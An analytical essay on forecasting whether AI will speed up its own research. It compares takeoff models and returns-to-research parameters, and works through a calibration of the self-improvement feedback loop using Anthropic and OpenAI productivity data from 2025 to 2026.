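Older forecasts also show that an accurate date is weak evidence for the reasoning behind it. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers with the brain in about 2000 and forecast human-level AI for the late 2020s. Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 and got 2010, then revised his forecast to 2040 in 1999. If AI reaches human level in 2028, Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts will look accurate, but that won't show whether they were right about the brain or about chips.

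Averaging can also hide errors in a grade. *AI 2027* received roughly 80 percent for company finances, but that grade combines revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, with valuation, which was behind it.

### Different feedback, same history

Davidson added research by AI to Cotra's framework, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The change made almost no difference to the years before 2025, because AI automates almost nothing that early in his model. Even with Crox's faster growth, AI barely changes the overall pace until 2028, when it automates more than 80 percent of research. Data from 2020 to 2025 therefore can't test the part of the model that brings the date forward by ten years.

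In METR's equation, weak and strong feedback give similar results until AI does a large share of research tasks. AI that does a share f of the tasks multiplies the speed of software progress by 1/(1−f) raised to the exponent for labor. The table compares weak feedback, with an exponent of 0.2, to strong feedback, with an exponent of 0.6.

| Share of research tasks AI does | Speed-up with weak feedback | Speed-up with strong feedback |
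|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.52 |
| 90% | 1.58 | 3.98 |
| 99% | 2.51 | 15.8 |

If AI did 10 percent of the work during 2025 and almost none before, the models' software levels would differ by about 5 percent at the end of that year. A modeler could remove this gap by slightly changing the constant that sets the scale of progress. But at 99 percent automation, progress is more than six times as fast in one model as in the other.

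The returns to research cause the same difficulty. To match the threefold progress in Epoch AI's data, Crox kept Davidson's r at 1.25 and raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4-fold a year. Inputs that grow 4.4-fold a year with an r of 0.74 match it equally well. But in the simple loop with full automation, progress would accelerate with the first r and slow down with the second.

Nine months of time-horizon data can't determine the shape of that curve either. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, it grows 4-fold in that period, and if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, it grows 4.3-fold. But starting from 15 minutes, the two curves reach a horizon of one working month more than a year apart. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this disagreement a huge weakness of their method and have begun using coding uplift and revenue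 as alternative ways to set the capability needed to automate coding.

Evidence about the feedback has only begun to appear since then. In late 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

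Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a much less dramatic view from OpenAI's records of real work. In those records, the length of task that AI completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* implies. Both findings could be right, since one concerns how fast a company's models improve and the other concerns how much of its everyday work they can finish. An analyst would need both kinds of data from the same company to distinguish weak feedback from strong. In METR's equation, a 1.7-fold speed-up of software progress requires AI to do 93 percent of research tasks if the exponent is 0.2, but only 59 percent if it is 0.6.

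## Whether data from human-led research can describe automated research

Most takeoff forecasts estimate r using data from years in which people did nearly all the research, then apply it to years in which AI will do it. Such a forecast is reliable only if several things stay the same when AI takes over the research.

### What has to stay the same

Data from human-led research can describe automated research only if a unit of AI research effort improves software as much as a unit of human effort did. Cunningham and colleagues assume this when they combine people, AI and compute into one quantity, but they also describe an experiment in which the assumption failed. AI agents tried to speed up the training code from the public GPT-2 contest. Based on interviews, human labor had cost an estimated $2,500 or so for each 1 percent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply,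 but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. These results come from a single run, but they suggest that a forecast would predict progress that is too fast if it treated spending on agents as human-quality research. The forecast would be too slow if AI had ideas that no number of human researchers would have had, because the historical data contain no examples of that.

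The forecast also assumes that the exponents λ and β keep their values when AI does the research. Copies of an AI can share code and records directly, which would raise λ and make the forecast too slow. But copies of one model might all try the same ideas, which would lower λ and make the forecast too fast.

β will probably rise as software nears its limits. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how much an improvement in AI adds to later research with how much harder further progress becomes. The ratio of the two has to exceed one for improvements to build on each other. In his main example, the rate at which research gets harder is inversely proportional to the remaining distance to the limit. If the ratio starts at 1.5 and AI's contribution stays constant, it falls to one after a third of the distance. A forecast with a constant β would miss this and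 be too fast, though a new paradigm that moved the limit further away would have the opposite effect.

Forecasters also have to assume that labor and compute substitute for each other as easily in extreme proportions as in the proportions laboratories have used so far. The table shows how much research effort rises when labor grows and compute stays fixed, with compute weighted at 70 percent.

| Increase in labor | σ = 1 | σ = 0.8 |
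|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.23-fold | 1.22-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 7.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

No historical data could distinguish 1.23 from 1.22, but a forecaster who wrongly chose σ = 1 would overestimate research effort by more than a factor of two after a thousandfold increase in labor. The error would instead be an underestimate if AI researchers invented ways of working that need much less compute.

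The last assumption is that progress made while compute was growing would have continued with fixed compute. If the best methods save more compute in larger training runs, as the retraining experiments suggest, this assumption makes the forecast too fast. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have found such methods because they kept buying more chips. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as academic groups do now. Subtracting all scale-dependent progress from the historical rate could therefore make the forecast too slow. No frontier laboratory has worked with fixed compute long enough to show how much its research would change.

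### Reasons to use the data anyway

The difficulty of finding new ideas may depend on the problem rather than on who works on it. If an improvement is hard to find because it requires many changes that work only in combination, it is hard for an AI to find too. β may therefore carry over to automated research better than λ, because β describes the improvements left to find and λ describes the researchers looking for them. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas were getting harder to find in industries with very different researchers and tools, which supports this view, although all of those researchers were human.

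Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If AI can do this routine work, automated research may resemble the research in the historical record. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but many of the improvements in the GPT-2 contest were small ones of this kind.

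Algorithmic progress has also been fairly steady, and AI capability has risen roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues consider this steadiness good enough for a benchmark, but they don't expect it to last if AI starts to speed up research substantially.

Without historical data, forecasters would have to rely on judgment alone. In a study published in August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 percent and the median superforecaster at 8 percent. Nine months later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist before 2029. These forecasts concern different events, and a reader can't tell which assumptions explain the gap between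 them. In a model, critics can at least find a wrong input, as they did with Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress.

### Reasons to distrust it

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the equation that connects AI capability to research. That equation depends on what they call "the returns to intelligence" and on how people and AI differ, both of which researchers understand poorly. In a METR note on the paper, two of its authors call this connection the most uncertain part of the model.

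Suppose each small gain in AI capability has so far raised research effort by 2 percent. The increase might stay at 2 percent, or it might jump to 30 percent once AI can manage whole projects. Data from before that point would fit both possibilities equally well.

Burtsev adds that analysts can infer little about the strength of the feedback from the speed of progress. A laboratory can progress quickly by buying more chips and hiring more people, even if each improvement in AI does little for later research. Improvements can also build on each other slowly. Suppose that research productivity would halve every year without help from AI, that an improvement takes six months to reach the next generation of AI, and that Burtsev's ratio is 1.1. In his equations, the extra progress from one improvement then takes about 14 years to double. Nobody would notice such a loop in a graph of benchmark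 scores. To detect it, analysts would have to measure how much each of several generations of AI helps research and how much harder research becomes over that time.

Data from one company can miss part of the loop as well. Suppose that two laboratories in Burtsev's model each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined ratio is 1.1.

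*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

### A calibration with one unknown

Cunningham and colleagues get around part of this difficulty by not specifying the whole equation. They ask only how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable than it is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates with the benchmark method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Acceleration sustains itself if

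r · (rise in research effort per index point) · (index points per e-fold of software) > 1

Historical data supply two of the three terms:

- r is 1, from their rough calibration in which software and research effort both triple every year.
- An e-fold of software adds 6.5 index points. They get this number from the relationship between the index and training compute across models, and assume that better software has the same effect as more compute.

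The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured this term directly. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, another recent model. If research effort had quadrupled over the 16 points, each point would have added

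ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent

The product of the three terms is 1 · 0.087 · 6.5 = 0.56, so the loop's strength is a little over half the threshold. For the loop to reach the threshold on average, research effort would have had to rise by a factor of e^(16/6.5), or almost 12.

The fourfold figure is a generous estimate from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, who compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat smaller, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it gave little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, because of how the survey was framed, and because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

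Even if the figure of a fourfold gain per person is accurate, research effort would not quadruple, because the laboratory wouldn't have four times as many chips. With a weight of 30 percent on labor, research effort would rise only by a factor of 4^0.3, or about 1.5.

### Changing the historical terms

In the next table, the fourfold gain stays fixed and one historical term changes at a time. The last column is the product of the three terms, which has to exceed one.

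| Assumption | r | Rise in effort needed per index point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| Software improves 3.5-fold a year | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| Software improves sixfold a year | 1.63 | 9% | 0.92 |
| Software improves tenfold a year | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows 4.4-fold a year | 0.74 | 21% | 0.42 |
| An e-fold of software adds 3.25 points | 1.00 | 31% | 0.28 |

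With Ho's best guess of tenfold software progress a year, the loop is already strong enough, but that rate is hard to reconcile with the index's measured rise. At 6.5 points per e-fold, tenfold progress adds 15 index points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Software progress would therefore account for almost all of the rise, leaving almost none to larger training runs. That is possible only if training compute has hardly grown, which Ho thinks may be true of the recent period.

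Threefold progress a year accounts for 7 points of the index's annual rise, and the other 7 to 9 points must come from compute. Training compute would have to grow about three- to fourfold a year to add that much, which is close to the measured rates. So the published calibration is at least consistent with how fast the index has risen.

The 3.25 in the last row is only an illustration, but the true value may be lower than 6.5. Newer models usually have both more training compute and better software. If the regression does not fully separate the two, its estimate of the gains from compute includes some of the gains from software, and 6.5 is too high.

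### Lower and rising gains

The 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the effect began at zero with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and rose in a straight line, its current value is twice the average.

The table applies this to the fourfold gain and to smaller ones. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. The 1.5-fold row is the fourfold gain adjusted for compute.

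| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Loop strength with a constant effect | Current loop strength with a rising effect | Further points to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.13 | already past it |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 | 12 |
| 1.5-fold | 0.17 | 0.34 | 31 |
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.27 | 43 |

At 14 points a year, the loop would reach the threshold in less than a year with a twofold gain and in about three years with a 1.4-fold gain. The finding that the loop is too weak therefore depends on averaging. With the most generous survey figure and a rising effect, the loop would already be strong enough.

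However, the effect can't keep rising linearly. Cunningham and colleagues derive a second formula from spending. An older study of the tradeoff between training and inference implies that one index point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If laboratories spend their money efficiently, each point then raises research effort by that percentage multiplied by AI labor's share of research spending. With a share of 10 percent, one point adds 1.5 to 3 percent. For one point to add 15 percent, AI labor would have to make up about half of all research spending under the 30 percent estimate, and slightly more than all of it under the 15 percent estimate. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the underlying estimates are out of date and come from two studies with different tasks and models.

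The calculation leaves out another loop, in which AI makes AI cheaper to run and so increases the supply of research labor. This loop would add to the strength of the main one. They think it is weak for now, because the agents in the GPT-2 experiment gained so little from extra spending.

It also uses an index of general ability. AI could improve much faster at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can check the results, than at other work. Each index point would then add more to research effort than before, and software progress could accelerate without a similar acceleration in AI's other abilities.

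The two METR authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration's main advantage is that its unknown term describes research that AI is already helping with, so laboratories can measure the term repeatedly as their models improve. The other two terms still rely on the assumptions that AI effort counts like human effort and that software improves capability the way compute does.

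### What laboratories could measure

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish without giving away much. In addition to the staffing and spending figures that r requires, they ask for:

| Data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth of the software level |
| Efficiency gains at several sizes of training run | Whether software and compute affect capability equally |
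| Yearly research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth of research effort |
| Inference compute used for research, by field and year | AI labor's share of research spending |
| A randomized trial of access to more capable models | Rise in research effort per index point |
| Results of agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems at different budgets | How quickly returns to AI labor diminish |

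*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper from the research organization GovAI, proposes similar metrics, including how researchers divide their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital.

Much of the data the companies published in 2026 measures activity. By the second quarter, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Researchers had also received more compute, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone.

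Anthropic's tests suggest that AI labor still differs from human labor. On a fixed task of speeding up training code, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Judgment improved less. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude rated the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

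OpenAI's data are similarly uneven. The company reports that its agents succeeded at 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of attempts to write code for running and serving models. According to iXBT, researchers told OpenAI that the core ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people, although some pre-training researchers had developed ideas together with agents.

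Anthropic reports that AI led 26 percent of research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the August figure comes from an index that uses internal documents and Slack messages to rate work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous.

To estimate the resulting rise in research effort, suppose that AI-led work takes no human time and that people move to the remaining tasks. The labor available for those tasks then grew 1.35-fold in six months, or by about 4 percent per index point at recent rates. If AI's share later rose from 60 to 90 percent over a similar period, this labor would grow fourfold, or by 17 to 20 percent per point. The same increase in AI's share has a larger effect when less human work remains. But with a weight of 30 percent on labor, total research effort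 would rise by only 5 to 6 percent per point even at this later stage.

An OpenAI survey comes closer to providing the data needed for calibration. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. OpenAI instead asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount.

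If losing 40 percent of a team is as bad as losing the agents, then the agents make each person about 1/0.6, or 1.7, times as productive. This is within the range from METR's survey and far below fourfold. The two answers also imply how much compute matters relative to labor. If σ is one and w is the weight on compute, the losses are equal when

0.7^w = 0.6^(1−w)

This gives a w of 0.59, close to the cost shares from company accounts. With that value, the agents raise total research effort by about 23 percent. That is 1.3 percent per point over 16 index points, less than a tenth of what the calibration requires.

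These are median opinions about losing agents for a short time, during which a team could postpone the work that depends most on them. But when researchers answer a question about tradeoffs, they compare agents with resources they know well, which may be easier than imagining their work without any AI. Asking the question again with each new model would show whether the effect of an index point is rising.

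There is still little data on spending. Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research compute during one week in July, but the calibration needs the split between experiments and AI labor. Companies also decide what to release, although OpenAI wants governments to require laboratories to report signs of self-improvement. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks that would make surveys and usage records from different companies easier to compare. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its employees have. Those evaluators could measure AI labor's share of research spending without waiting for the company to publish it.
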